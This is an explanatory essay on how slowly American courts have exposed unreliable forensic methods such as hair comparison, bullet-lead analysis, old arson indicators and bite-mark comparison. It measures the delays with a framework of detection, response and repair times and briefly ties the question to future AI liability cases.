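# How Long Courts Take to Expose Unreliable Technical Evidence, and What That Implies for AI

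## How is a court supposed to catch bad technical evidence, and how can its delay be measured?

Courts often decide cases on technical evidence. An examiner may compare two fingerprints, a fire investigator may read burn marks on a floor, or a computer program may work out whose DNA is in a mixed sample. Judges and jurors seldom know enough to check this work themselves, so they rely on trial procedure to separate sound methods from unsound ones.

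That procedure has let a good deal of bad evidence through. By 2016 DNA testing of old cases had cleared 342 people convicted in the United States. Many of those convictions rested partly on forensic experts who wrongly told juries that similar hairs, bullets, bite marks or shoe prints tied the defendant to the crime, as PCAST reported in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). (PCAST is the council of scientists and engineers that advises the American president.)

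How long courts take to notice such errors also matters outside criminal law. A government can test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for failures before release, or it can leave injured people to sue afterwards. If they sue, evidence about the AI system will go through much the same steps as evidence about a bullet.

### How an expert's opinion reaches the jury

American and British courts use the adversarial trial, in which the opposing parties find, present and attack the evidence before a neutral judge or jury. A party who wants technical evidence heard finds and calls an expert witness, and the other party may object. Whether that party objects matters a great deal, because under the American federal rules a judge need not make any finding about reliability when nobody objects, according to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the reference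 manual for federal judges.

Once a party objects, the judge rules on admissibility, meaning whether the jury may hear the evidence. The judge may decide on written arguments alone or hold a hearing and question the expert first. According to the National Academies' *The Admission of Forensic Science Evidence in Litigation*, the judge can admit the testimony, exclude it, or let the expert testify but limit what the expert may conclude.

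Once a judge admits expert evidence, the lawyers argue about its weight, or how far the jurors should believe it. The opposing lawyer cross-examines the expert and can call a rival one. Two examples from the 2025 manual show the difference between weight and admissibility. If an expert has enough studies to support an opinion but has not read every existing study, that is a question of weight. In *Stephens v. Union Pacific Railroad* (2019), two experts blamed a man's cancer on asbestos from his father's work clothes without knowing how much asbestos the father was exposed to at work. The appeal court held that they had too little information to support the opinion, which is a question of admissibility.

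### What the judge has to ask

For most of the twentieth century, American judges asked whether other people in the field accepted the method behind a piece of technical evidence. This is the Frye standard, named after *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder case in which the defendant offered a lie-detector test that measured blood pressure. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused the test because it had not "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". A judge applying Frye can more or less count how many people in the field accept the method.

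The difficulty with Frye is deciding whose acceptance of a method should count. If the field consists of people who practise the method for a living, they will presumably accept it. Giannelli (2018), in *Forensic Science*, a review of how courts have handled forensic methods, quotes the legal scholar Michael Saks's remark that Frye "cannot exclude astrology".

Congress enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975. Rule 702 let a qualified expert testify if the testimony would "assist" the jury, and it did not mention Frye. Lawyers argued for eighteen years over whether Frye still applied. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a civil case in which two families blamed the anti-nausea drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects. The trial judge had excluded the families' experts under Frye. The Supreme Court held that the Rules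 had replaced Frye as the standard in federal trials.

Under the Daubert standard the judge must personally decide whether the method is reliable. The Court suggested five things to consider:

- whether anyone has tested the method, or could;
- whether researchers have published it and had it peer reviewed;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards control how examiners carry it out;
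- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

None of the five factors is decisive alone, and general acceptance, the test from Frye, is now only the last of them. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that the majority was asking judges to become amateur scientists.

Two later rulings clarified the standard. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the plaintiff's experts relied on a study in which infant mice exposed to industrial chemicals developed a different cancer from his. The Supreme Court found too wide a gap between the data and the experts' conclusion. It also held that an appeal court should overturn a trial judge's ruling on an expert only for "abuse of discretion", a test under which a debatable ruling usually stands. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a case about a burst tyre, the Court extended the reliability requirement to every kind of expert, so an examiner cannot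 avoid it by calling the work a craft rather than a science.

The rule-makers wrote these decisions into Rule 702 in 2000. If the opponent challenges each point, a federal judge must now find that the witness is qualified and that:

- (a) the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
- (b) the testimony has enough facts or data behind it;
- (c) reliable principles and methods produced it;
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

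An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 gave (d) its current wording. Before then, the rule required that the expert had "reliably applied" the methods. Under the new text, the judge examines the opinion itself, so an opinion that goes further than the method allows fails the test. The amendment also put the burden of proof into the rule. The party offering the expert must show the court that "it is more likely than not" that all four requirements hold.

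That burden already existed, but many judges had overlooked it, treating gaps in an expert's data or mistakes in applying a method as questions of weight for the jury. *Daubert* itself gave them some support, since the opinion recommends cross-examination as the way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence". In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Capra (2024) describes the deliberations of the rules committee, which he served as reporter. He had drafted a plain ban on overstatement, and had given the committee a digest of rulings in which forensic experts overstated their conclusions in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases. The Justice Department opposed the ban, and other members feared disputes over every use of words like "definitely". The committee settled for the small change to (d), plus an explanatory note telling forensic experts to avoid claims of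 absolute certainty when their method is subjective. Capra thinks this was the best result available, though he concedes that rule-makers never know whether courts will follow them.

State courts choose their own standard. In 2018, Giannelli counted about forty American jurisdictions that had adopted Daubert in some form and a handful that still used Frye.

### Direct appeal and later challenges

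A convicted person can usually bring a direct appeal, which asks a higher court to look for legal errors in the trial. The appeal judges work from the trial record, which consists of the transcript, the exhibits and the rulings. *Detecting and Correcting Miscarriages of Justice* explains that they do not consider evidence that came to light afterwards, even evidence of innocence. If the defence objected to a bullet examiner's testimony and lost, the appeal judges can review that ruling, with the deference that *Joiner* requires. They cannot consider a study published ten years after the trial, because it is not in the record.

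Such a study has to wait for a later challenge, which lawyers call collateral or post-conviction review, where the prisoner goes back to a trial court and builds a new record. An article from the State Bar of Michigan describes this two-stage arrangement as the model in most states and the federal system, with Michigan an exception. The arrangement matters for measuring delay because a prisoner convicted on science that was later discredited will normally need the second stage. There the prisoner must overcome finality, the principle that a concluded case should stay closed except on narrow grounds.

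### What can be wrong with the evidence

Some methods have no valid basis, and an examiner's care does not make them safer to rely on. PCAST calls a method foundationally valid when suitable studies show that it gives repeatable and accurate results with a measured error rate. Bite-mark comparison does not meet this standard. In the few studies PCAST found, examiners typically named a wrong source more than ten per cent of the time, and they could not consistently agree on whether an injury was a human bite.

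Other methods work, but experts overstate what they can show. Phone records are useful evidence of the general area a phone was in, but they cannot give its precise location. In *United States v. Machado-Erazo* (2018), an expert still told the jury precisely where the defendant's phone had been. The appeal court held that the trial judge should not have allowed such precise testimony.

An examiner can also apply a valid method badly. Fingerprint comparison is the only method besides DNA analysis that PCAST found foundationally valid, though with caveats. Yet after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025) lists this error among the events that prompted the national review of forensic science published in 2009. An international committee found that confirmation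 bias contributed to the error, because the examiners leaned towards confirming a suspicion they already had.

Rule 702 covers a baseless method in part (c) and both overstatement and bad application in part (d). The last two are worth separating because people discover them in different ways. A second examiner can expose a bad application by redoing one comparison. That check does little against a baseless method, since two examiners with the same training may well make the same mistake, so somebody has to run a study in which the right answers are known. Overstatement can go unnoticed for as long as the whole profession overstates its findings in the same way. John Morgan studied 1,391 forensic examinations from 732 exonerations, cases in which officials had cleared a convicted person. Most of the errors he found in testimony about hair had met the standards of their day, according to the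 National Institute of Justice's summary of his study, *The Impact of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence on Wrongful Convictions* (2023).

Morgan's figures also suggest that the proportion of errors varies by method. Of 44 bite-mark examinations, 73 per cent involved a wrong identification or classification. Of 143 hair comparisons, 59 per cent had some error in the case, but only 20 per cent involved a wrong identification or classification. Every case in the sample was already a known wrongful conviction, so these percentages are not error rates for the methods in ordinary use.

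Judges can disagree about which fault is at issue. In *United States v. Protho* (2022), a fibre analyst conceded that her method could never trace a fibre to a single source. The majority approved of her restraint. A concurring judge would have excluded the evidence because the government had not shown that fibre comparison was reliable.

### Six dates and three delays

The life of an unreliable method in the courts has six dates worth recording:

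- *First use in court*: the earliest recorded case in which a party offered the method.
- *First published doubt*: the earliest publication arguing that the method, or what experts usually claim for it, lacks support.
- *Scientific rejection*: the date on which a national scientific body, or the method's own profession, first said so.
- *Appellate exclusion*: the first ruling by an appeal court that the method is too unreliable for a jury to hear.
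- *End of routine use*: the point at which examiners stop offering it as a matter of course.
- *Relief*: the date on which a court or other authority undoes the conviction of a particular person.

Subtracting one date from another gives three delays. Detection delay is the time from first use to scientific rejection. Response delay is the time from scientific rejection to appellate exclusion or to the end of routine use. Repair delay is the time from scientific rejection to relief for one convicted person.

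Suppose that examiners once claimed they could match a drip of wax to the exact candle it fell from. The method and its dates are invented.

| Event | Year |
|---|---|
| First use in court | 1970 |
| First published doubt | 1982 |
| A defendant is convicted on wax evidence | 1990 |
| Scientific rejection | 2004 |
| End of routine use | 2009 |
| Appellate exclusion | 2012 |
| Relief for that defendant | 2019 |

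The detection delay is 2004 − 1970 = 34 years, and for 22 of those years a published doubt was already available. The response delay is 5 years measured to the end of routine use, or 8 measured to the appeal ruling. The repair delay is 2019 − 2004 = 15 years. The defendant waited 29 years from conviction to relief, including 14 before any scientific body commented. The response and repair delays both start in 2004, so adding all three delays would count some years twice.

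The delay for wax matching can therefore be correctly given as 5, 8, 15, 29, 34, or 49 years from first use to relief, depending on whether one cares about the science, the courts or the prisoner. Real methods are more complicated, because each has as many repair delays as it has wrongly convicted people, and an exclusion in one state does not bind courts in another. Events can also happen out of order. If DNA clears a prisoner before anyone rejects the method that convicted him, the repair delay is negative.

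The early dates are the hardest to establish. Published opinions come largely from appeals, so a method that went unchallenged or helped produce a guilty plea may not appear in them for years. Courts may therefore have used a method before its earliest recorded use, so a detection delay measured from that date is a minimum.

The first published doubt is a worse starting point for measuring delay because it can be hard to date, as firearms comparison shows. *Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments* (2023) traces reported opinions back to the 1870s. In 1923 the Illinois Supreme Court called it "preposterous" that a police officer could tell which pistol had fired a bullet, when perhaps thousands had identical rifling. That could count as the first published doubt, but the judges had no experiments to go on. Another candidate came 71 years later, in 1994, when, as Giannelli notes,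 the law professor Margaret Berger wrote that courts had never made ballistics examiners demonstrate their ability to make unique identifications.

The Illinois ruling also distorts the response delay. If the ruling counts as the appellate exclusion and the National Academies' critical 2009 report counts as the scientific rejection, then the courts responded 86 years early. That figure is meaningless, because other courts did not follow Illinois and acceptance spread across the country from the 1930s.

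Sometimes the delay has no end date yet. In 2018 Giannelli reported that no published American decision had ever rejected bite-mark testimony, so the response delay for bite marks, measured to an appellate exclusion, had not ended by then.

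## How long did hair comparison, bullet-lead analysis and old fire-investigation rules last?

Three forensic methods have more or less fallen out of use in court. The FBI abandoned bullet-lead analysis, its laboratory reduced hair comparison to a preliminary check, and fire investigators rewrote their rules for recognising arson. These methods provide real years to replace the invented ones in the candle-wax example.

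### Microscopic hair comparison

A hair examiner views a hair from the crime scene and a hair from the suspect side by side under a comparison microscope. The examiner compares their colour, thickness, pigment clumping, outer scales and central core, and judges whether the two hairs could have come from the same person. The examiner makes this judgement without a score from an instrument or a rule for how many features must agree.

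In *Knoll v. State* (1882), the Wisconsin Supreme Court warned that expert testimony comparing hairs was dangerous, but few later judges heeded the warning. The FBI began using hair comparison in the 1950s, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Microscopic Hair Comparison*. When Rowe reviewed the field in *The Current Status of Microscopical Hair Comparisons* (2001), courts had accepted the method for more than a century.

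In court, examiners usually said that two hairs were "microscopically indistinguishable", or that the crime-scene hair was "consistent with" the defendant's. The value of this evidence depends on how many other people's hair would have looked the same, which nobody knew. A match is strong evidence if one person in ten thousand has similar hair, but weak if one in twenty does, because two or three people on a crowded bus would then match.

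In 1974 two Canadian researchers, Barry Gaudette and E. S. Keeping, compared hairs from 100 people and found very few pairs that they could not tell apart. They estimated the chance of a false match for a head hair at about 1 in 4,500. Critics pointed out that the examiner knew every pair came from two different people, and so had reason to keep looking until finding a difference. Nobody replaced the estimate with a better one. A reference article in *Forensic Sciences* (2005) still described counting how common each hair feature is as something laboratories could potentially do.

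Another warning came in the 1970s, when a federal programme sent test samples to crime laboratories and most of the police laboratories got four of the five hair samples wrong. Frank Seay, a federal judge in Oklahoma, cited those results in *Williamson v. Reynolds* (1995), when he ordered a new trial for Ron Williamson, who was on death row. Seay wrote that he had found no sign that hair comparison met any of the Daubert requirements. The appeal court upheld the new trial because Williamson's lawyer had performed badly. It also held that Daubert was the wrong test for reviewing a state conviction, so Seay's finding had no binding force. DNA testing cleared Williamson in 1999.

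DNA testing, rather than judges, exposed hair comparison as unreliable. By 1996 the Justice Department was reporting that DNA testing had cleared 28 people, many of whom juries had convicted partly on hair comparison, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. That year the FBI began testing mitochondrial DNA, which survives in a hair shaft even when the root is missing. People inherit it from their mothers, so it can rule out a suspect but cannot distinguish one from relatives in the same maternal line.

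The new mitochondrial DNA test made it possible to check microscopic hair comparisons independently. Houck and Budowle (2002), in *Correlation of microscopic and mitochondrial DNA analysis of hairs*, reviewed human hairs that the FBI Laboratory had received between 1996 and 2000. In 80 of 170 examinations, examiners using a microscope had linked a hair to a known person. Mitochondrial DNA ruled out that person in nine of the 80, or about 11 per cent.

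That figure depends on how many of the suspects had actually left the hair. Police mostly send in hair from people they already suspect, and when the suspect did leave the hair, a match is correct however weak the method is. A sample with more innocent suspects would have produced a higher proportion of wrong matches. The nine are also a minimum, because the DNA test could not catch a wrong match when the suspect shared a mitochondrial type with the person who left the hair. Houck and Budowle concluded that microscopic examination was useful and that combining it with DNA made both stronger. That is reasonable if examiners always run the DNA test as well, but for decades they had no such test.

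*A Comparison Study of Hair Examination Methodologies* (2004) supports this, though it used a very small set of samples. DNA analysis was inconclusive for 40 per cent of the hairs and matched the rest correctly. Microscopic comparison gave an answer for every hair, but one in five was wrong. Laboratories can manage inconclusive results much more easily than wrong results that appear certain.

By about 2000 the FBI routinely ran mitochondrial DNA tests on hairs that its examiners had matched under the microscope, so the old method became a way of choosing which hairs to test. The FBI later had to review thousands of older cases. No national scientific body condemned the method until 2009, when a National Academies report found no scientific support for using hair comparison to identify a person without nuclear DNA. The law in some states hardly changed. Kentucky's highest court had declared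 hair comparison reliable, and the Kentucky Department of Public Advocacy (2020) reported that precedent there still allowed many of the kinds of evidence the 2009 report had criticised.

### Bullet-lead analysis

Police used bullet-lead analysis when they had no gun, or when a bullet was too mangled to show marks from the barrel. A chemist measured tiny amounts of seven elements in the lead, including antimony, arsenic and copper, and compared the crime-scene bullet with cartridges from the suspect's home. In the early decades the measurement required a nuclear reactor, but later chemists used a machine that identifies elements by the light they give off when heated.

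In *Compositional Analysis of Bullet Lead as Forensic Evidence* (2005), Finkelstein and Levin describe how the FBI declared a match. The examiner took three fragments of each bullet, averaged the measurements for each element, and drew a band of two standard deviations on either side of the average. If the bands for the two bullets overlapped on all seven elements, the FBI called the bullets "analytically indistinguishable". Two bullets could therefore differ by up to four standard deviations on an element and still match.

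This was close to textbook practice, though it sounds lax. Keeping the overall error risk to 5 per cent across seven elements allows 0.05/7, or about 0.7 per cent, for each element. With only three fragments per bullet, that permits a difference of 4.14 standard deviations. The weakness was estimating the standard deviation from so few fragments. Finkelstein and Levin calculate that if the FBI had estimated it from its large store of past measurements, the permitted difference would have dropped to about 2.2 standard deviations, and fewer bullets from different pots of lead would have passed as matches.

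The inferences experts drew from bullet-lead analysis were a bigger problem than the chemistry. The National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004) collected testimony from published cases, starting with a 1974 Oregon appeal in which the expert said only that a bullet could have come from the same batch of metal as the defendant's. Later experts made stronger claims. In *United States v. Davis* (1996), the expert told the jury that the matching bullets must have come from the same box or from boxes that one company made on the same day. In a Texas murder case against James Earhart, an FBI examiner, John Riley, said that after 21 years' experience he could determine whether bullets came from the same box. He put the likelihood of two .22 bullets sharing a batch at about 0.000025 per cent, then conceded that one batch might contain several hundred thousand bullets. Texas executed Earhart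 in August 1999 (Gallagher 2005, *Shooting Holes in Bullet Analysis*).

Anyone who had visited a lead smelter could have seen the problem with bullet-lead analysis. Most American bullets are made from lead recycled from old car batteries. A smelter melts the lead in pots, and a full 200,000-pound pot yields about 35 million .22 bullets. The bullet factory presses the lead into wire, cuts the wire into slugs and tips them into bins, where slugs from different melts mix. A box of fifty cartridges may therefore contain as many as fourteen different compositions, and thousands of other boxes may contain bullets of any one of those compositions. A packing date on the box does not show when the lead was poured.

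The figure of fourteen compositions comes from a 1991 conference paper by FBI scientists. Charles Peters, who co-wrote it, was the examiner in the case that did the most to end the method.

#### The Behn case

In July 1995 someone shot Robert Rose, a New Jersey coin dealer, four times in the head. Prosecutors charged Michael Behn, who had coins that had belonged to Rose and said he had paid $40,000 in cash for them. The case was circumstantial. Eleven days before the trial, the prosecution handed over a report by Peters. Behn's lawyers asked for more time, and the judge refused, saying they could quickly find their own expert.

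According to Judge Weissbard's opinion in *State of New Jersey v. Michael S. Behn* (2005), Peters told the jury that each source of lead was unique and that the fragments in Rose's body came either from Behn's box or from other boxes made on the same day. Under cross-examination he said he did not know whether a lead producer could sell the same batch over several months, and had no way of knowing whether it sold the same lead to different ammunition companies. These answers left a gap in his reasoning, but the defence had no expert to explain it to the jury, although it had found one to answer every other prosecution expert. In closing, the prosecutor suggested a 99.9987 per cent likelihood that the bullets came from the same lot, and the jury convicted Behn.

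Behn's sister Jacqueline, who taught criminology, had spent between 150 and 200 hours looking for a rival expert before and during the trial. Most of the articles she found were by FBI staff, so she called the FBI and reached its chief metallurgist, William Tobin, who told her that his position prevented him from helping. Tobin retired in 1998, and about a year later a former FBI whistleblower, Frederic Whitehurst, put the two back in touch. By then Tobin had his own doubts about the method. According to Gallagher, Tobin had never done this kind of testing himself and was stunned when he read in trial transcripts what his former colleagues were claiming.

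Tobin recruited Erik Randich, a metallurgist at a nuclear weapons laboratory, and two specialists from lead smelters. They asked the smelters for their records, which apparently nobody had done before. The records showed separate batches with the same composition, and Randich found matching bullets made more than ten years apart. The team published its results in September 2002.

In 2003 a judge denied Behn a new trial, calling the research "newly assembled argument" rather than new evidence, because experts on bullet lead had existed in 1997. The appeal court reversed that ruling on 7 March 2005. Weissbard reasoned that no amount of diligence could have turned up the research at the time of the trial, because nobody had done it yet. CBS News, in *Bullet IDs Slammed As Bad Science*, reported that this was believed to be the first ruling to overturn a conviction because of the FBI's lead analysis.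 But the court said in a footnote that some form of the testimony might be admissible at the retrial, so the ruling does not count as an appellate exclusion.

The prosecutors chose to retry Behn without the bullet-lead evidence. A second jury convicted him in April 2006, and he again received a life sentence, according to *Coin dealers killer gets life term*, a local news story that survives as a post on a coin collectors' forum. So although the case discredited bullet-lead analysis, it did not show that the analysis had helped convict an innocent man.

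#### The 2004 report and the end of the test

By 2002 Tobin and Randich were testifying against the FBI's examiners, and the FBI asked the National Research Council to review bullet-lead analysis. In its February 2004 report, the council was milder than the critics on several points. It approved of the measuring instrument, and it thought the argument over whether lead is evenly mixed within one melt hardly mattered, because two matching bullets must at least have come from an evenly mixed part of it. It also had no evidence that manufacturers ship particular batches to particular regions. Tobin disagreed on this last point. In one area he studied, everyone who bought bullets during a certain period could buy only bullets of similar composition.

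The report was firm about what a witness may say. The strength of a match depends on the likelihood ratio:

*probability of a match if the bullets came from the same melt ÷ probability of a match if they came from different melts*

The committee supposed, for illustration, that bullets from the same melt match 90 per cent of the time and bullets from different melts match once in 500. A match would then multiply the odds of a common melt by 0.90/0.002 = 450. But the odds before the test depend on the other evidence against the defendant, which is for the jury to weigh and about which a chemist has no special knowledge. An expert who says that two bullets "probably" came from the same melt has assumed those earlier odds without saying so. The FBI could not supply the ratio either, because nobody had measured either of its two probabilities for the test as the FBI ran it. Even proof of a common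 melt would fall far short of showing a common owner, because one melt may have made millions of bullets.

On the day the report came out, the FBI defended bullet-lead analysis by pointing to about fifty peer-reviewed articles and saying that the science had "continually withstood legal challenges". But according to Tobin's affidavit in the Behn case, every article published before 2002 dealt with how to measure the lead, not with what a match meant. The committee had also already written that acceptance by courts is not the same as acceptance by scientists, partly because defence lawyers had seldom challenged the method.

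The laboratory stopped testing anyway, but did not disclose this until about thirteen months later, as Post (2005) reported in *FBI bullet test misses target*. It permanently ended the method on 1 September 2005, mainly because neither scientists nor bullet makers could say how significant a match was (FBI, 2007). The FBI had run the test in about 2,500 cases since the early 1980s and presented the results in court in fewer than 20 per cent of them, or fewer than 500 trials. A match may also have persuaded some defendants in the other cases to plead guilty.

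Appellate courts began excluding bullet-lead evidence the next year. In *Ragland v. Commonwealth* (2006), the Kentucky Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Justice Cooper, that the trial judge should not have admitted the evidence under the Daubert standard. The case shows how judges had missed the fault. The trial judge had gone through each Daubert factor, but applied them to the measuring instrument, which everyone agreed was sound, and not to the conclusions the examiner drew from it. A simpler objection was that the manufacturer packed twenty bullets to a box and police had found all twenty, seventeen in the box and three in the rifle, so the bullet that killed the victim would have been the twenty-first.

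Maryland's highest court reached the same result under Frye in *Clemons v. State*, an April 2006 opinion by Judge Battaglia. Peters had told the jury that a match narrowed nine billion cartridges to tens of thousands, but the National Research Council's upper figure was 35 million. Tobin had compared a lead match to finding that two people both own blue jeans. A lower appeal court had refused to consider the issue, saying that Clemons's lawyer should have repeated his objection after the judge overruled it.

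These rulings did not undo older convictions. In *Ronnie Lee Bowling v. Commonwealth of Kentucky* (2008), the Kentucky Supreme Court refused a new trial to a man whose jury had heard bullet-lead testimony. Maryland's court did grant one to James Kulbicki, who was convicted by a jury in 1995, ruling that his lawyers should have found the FBI's 1991 paper. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in October 2015, holding that competent lawyers in 1995 had no reason to doubt a method that courts widely accepted (Duke Law, *Reversal in MD v. Kulbicki*, 2015).

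### The signs of arson

Fire investigators infer the cause of a fire from the damage. For much of the twentieth century they learned the signs of arson from older investigators, and two signs mattered especially. Crazed glass, a window covered in a web of fine cracks, supposedly meant that the fire had heated very fast because somebody had used petrol or a similar fuel. Pour patterns, irregular puddle-shaped burns on a floor, supposedly showed where the arsonist had splashed the fuel. In court, an investigator would list the signs and conclude that the fire was deliberate. Hair or bullet evidence can link a defendant to a crime, but the fire investigator's opinion was often the only proof that a crime had taken place, which made it unusually powerful.

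It is hard to say when these signs were first used in court. They were in wide use by 1977, when John Boudreau and colleagues surveyed the field for the Justice Department in *Arson and Arson Investigation*. The survey reported that the signs had received little or no scientific testing and recommended experiments. Little testing followed, and in 1980 a handbook from the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, repeated the claim about crazed glass.

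The tests came about ten years later, and the most important one was meant to help a prosecution. In October 1990 a house fire on Lime Street in Jacksonville, Florida, killed six people. Gerald Lewis, who escaped with his small son, said that the boy had set fire to the sofa. Investigators saw pour patterns and suspected Lewis of murder. The prosecutors hired two fire experts, John Lentini and John DeHaan, who found a nearly identical house close by that was due for demolition. They furnished it to match and lit the sofa without petrol. They had expected the room to take at least 15 minutes to be fully alight, but it took less than five, and the floor showed the same kind of patterns. The prosecutors dropped the case.

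A process called flashover can leave burn patterns on a floor that look just like those from a spill of burning liquid. Hot smoke collects under the ceiling and radiates heat downwards until nearly everything in the room that can burn catches fire at about the same time. The floor then burns too, unevenly, depending on what lies on it and where air comes in.

In October 1991 a wildfire destroyed about three thousand homes in the hills around Oakland, California. Nobody had poured petrol through these houses, so they could be used to check whether supposed signs of arson also appeared in other fires. Lentini and two colleagues inspected fifty of them and found many of these signs, including crazed glass in a dozen. Lentini then heated glass in a laboratory. Fast heating did not craze it, but cold water on hot glass did, so crazed glass was more likely to be caused by firefighters' hoses than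 by arson.

In February 1992 the National Fire Protection Association, which writes safety standards, published NFPA 921, a guide to fire investigation. It told investigators to form hypotheses and test them, and it warned that several of the traditional signs of arson had innocent explanations. Its publication is the best date for the scientific rejection of the old rules, because the guide came from within the profession. Many investigators resented it. In the insurance case *Michigan Millers v. Benfield*, the International Association of Arson Investigators argued to a federal appeal court that judges should not hold its members to the Daubert standard. The court disagreed in 1998 and upheld the exclusion of testimony from an investigator who could not explain scientifically why he thought a fire was deliberate. The association endorsed the guide in 2000.

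Investigators still performed poorly after a guide was endorsed. In 2005 federal agents in Las Vegas burned two furnished rooms for about two minutes past flashover and asked 53 investigators to identify the quarter of each room where the fire had begun. For each room, three investigators chose the correct quarter, whereas guessing would have produced about thirteen correct answers.

#### Cameron Todd Willingham and Han Tak Lee

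Willingham's three small daughters died in a fire at their home in Corsicana, Texas, on 23 December 1991. A deputy state fire marshal, Manuel Vasquez, told the jury that the fire was arson, citing crazed glass, pour patterns and other signs. A prisoner also testified, claiming that Willingham had confessed to him. The jury convicted Willingham in August 1992, even though the profession had rejected those signs of arson six months earlier in NFPA 921.

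Early in 2004 Gerald Hurst, a chemist who had taken up arson cases, examined the testimony and found no valid evidence of arson. His report reached the governor's office and the state parole board before the execution on 17 February 2004. Five years later Craig Beyler, a fire scientist hired by the Texas Forensic Science Commission, also concluded that the evidence did not support a finding of arson. No court has overturned the conviction. The two experts' findings mean that the state had no sound basis for saying there had been a crime, though they do not show how the fire began or prove innocence.

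Han Tak Lee, a shopkeeper from New York, took his mentally ill daughter to a religious retreat in Pennsylvania in July 1989. She died when their cabin burned down. At his trial in 1990, the prosecution's experts relied on the same kinds of signs and said he had spread more than sixty gallons of fuel. He was sentenced to life without parole. Pennsylvania's courts rejected his later challenges, and a federal appeal court did not let him develop the new fire science as evidence until 2012. By then the state conceded that much of the old testimony was wrong, but argued that the remaining evidence was enough. A federal magistrate judge disagreed in 2014, calling much of what the jury had heard "little more than superstition". Lee left prison that August, after 24 years, and the appeal court upheld his release in 2015.

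### The delays compared

| | Hair comparison | Bullet lead | Signs of arson |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recorded use in court | 1882 | 1974 | Unclear; common by 1977 |
| First published doubt | 1882 | 2002 | 1977 |
| Scientific rejection | 2009 | 2004 | 1992 |
| End of routine use | About 2000 (FBI, without DNA) | 2005 | About 2000 |
| Appellate exclusion | No settled date | 2006 | 1998 |
| Relief in one case | Williamson, 1995 | Behn, 2005 | Lee, 2014 |
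| **Detection delay** | 127 years | 30 years | At least 15 years |
| **Response delay** | −9 years | 1 to 2 years | 6 to 8 years |
| **Repair delay** | −14 years | 1 year | 22 years |

Some of these entries are debatable. Counting from the FBI's adoption of hair comparison in the 1950s would more than halve its detection delay. The end date for the signs of arson is the year the investigators' association endorsed NFPA 921, but some investigators kept using the signs after that. In 1998 the court ruled on one investigator's reasoning and did not reject crazed glass or pour patterns in general. Behn's repair delay of one year makes the system look better than it was, because he had already spent seven years in prison before the National Research Council reported.

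Even so, detecting the problem took far longer than responding to it for both hair and bullet lead, and probably for arson too. I suspect the response times differ because of how many people had to change their minds, an explanation that at least fits all three histories. One laboratory did nearly all the country's bullet-lead work and could end it with a single decision, while fires were investigated by thousands of local officials whom nobody could order to stop using the old rules.

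In all three histories, the people who exposed the flaws could compare the experts' conclusions with something independent. The FBI's scientists had a DNA test, Randich had the smelters' records, and Lentini and DeHaan had a house they had set on fire. Cross-examination had not exposed the flaws, even when the lawyer asked the right questions, as Behn's did. Litigation did help by producing the transcripts that alarmed Tobin and by giving Jacqueline Behn a reason to keep telephoning metallurgists. But Tobin estimated that he and his colleagues, who had rare expertise in the subject, needed about three years to find the flaws in bullet-lead analysis, while Behn's lawyers had received Peters's report only eleven days before the trial.

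## Why are bite marks and shaken baby syndrome still being fought over after fifty years?

Bite-mark comparison and shaken baby syndrome have kept their defenders, unlike hair comparison, bullet-lead analysis and the old signs of arson, which lost most of theirs after being tested. Both took hold in the 1970s, and in 2026 judges were still deciding what to do about people convicted on such evidence.

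Their scientific standing is very different, though. The National Academies, PCAST and the National Institute of Standards and Technology have all found that bite-mark comparison lacks scientific support. The main pediatric societies still support the diagnosis once known as shaken baby syndrome, although some engineers and doctors dispute it.

### What bite-mark comparison assumes

Forensic odontologists are dentists who work on legal cases. Much of their work is identifying bodies from dental records, which nobody seriously disputes. To compare a bite mark with a suspect's teeth, they photograph the injury next to a ruler and make a cast of the teeth. They then trace the biting edges onto a transparent sheet and lay it over the photograph.

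Identifying someone from a bite mark only works if no two people's front teeth are arranged alike, and if skin records the arrangement accurately enough to show whose teeth made the mark.

A 1984 calculation by the odontologist Raymond Rawson and colleagues lent support to the first assumption. They estimated that each front tooth could sit in about 150 distinguishable positions. If six teeth varied independently, that would allow 150⁶ arrangements, or about 11 trillion, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. But tooth positions are correlated, because a crowded tooth pushes its neighbours and some jaw shapes are much more common than others. Mary Bush and colleagues at the University at Buffalo found such correlations when they measured several hundred sets of teeth. They also found people whose front teeth matched within measurement error. Rawson testified against Ray Krone,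 whom an Arizona jury convicted of murder in 1992. DNA cleared Krone ten years later.

The second assumption is probably the weaker one. In 2009 Bush's group clamped one set of teeth onto the skin of human corpses 23 times. No two of the marks had the same measurements, and some were badly distorted. Odontologists objected that dead skin does not bruise or swell as living skin does. That is true, but bruising spreads blood beyond the point of contact and swelling changes the shape of the mark, so a bite on a living person is unlikely to be a more accurate record.

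Two odontologists, Iain Pretty and Adam Freeman, ran the most damaging test of bite-mark analysis. They showed photographs of 100 injuries to board-certified colleagues and asked only about the steps that come before matching a bite to a suspect: whether the photograph was good enough to judge, whether the injury was a human bite, and whether individual tooth marks were visible. At least 90 per cent of the examiners agreed on all three questions for only eight of the 100 injuries.

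### How an unusual case became a precedent

A Texas court heard evidence about bites in a piece of cheese in 1954, but the ruling that led American courts to admit bite marks in skin was *People v. Marx* (1975). Somebody had killed an elderly woman in California and bitten her nose so deeply that the teeth left a three-dimensional impression. Three dentists testified that the teeth were Walter Marx's. The appeal court accepted that there was no established science of identifying people from bites, but it allowed the testimony, reasoning that jurors could judge the casts and photographs for themselves instead of trusting the dentists blindly.

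The dentists in *Marx* had stressed that the bite mark was exceptionally clear. Later courts cited the case when dealing with ordinary bruises, and then cited one another. *Marx* became evidence that courts accepted the method, even though the ruling had openly done without a scientific basis.

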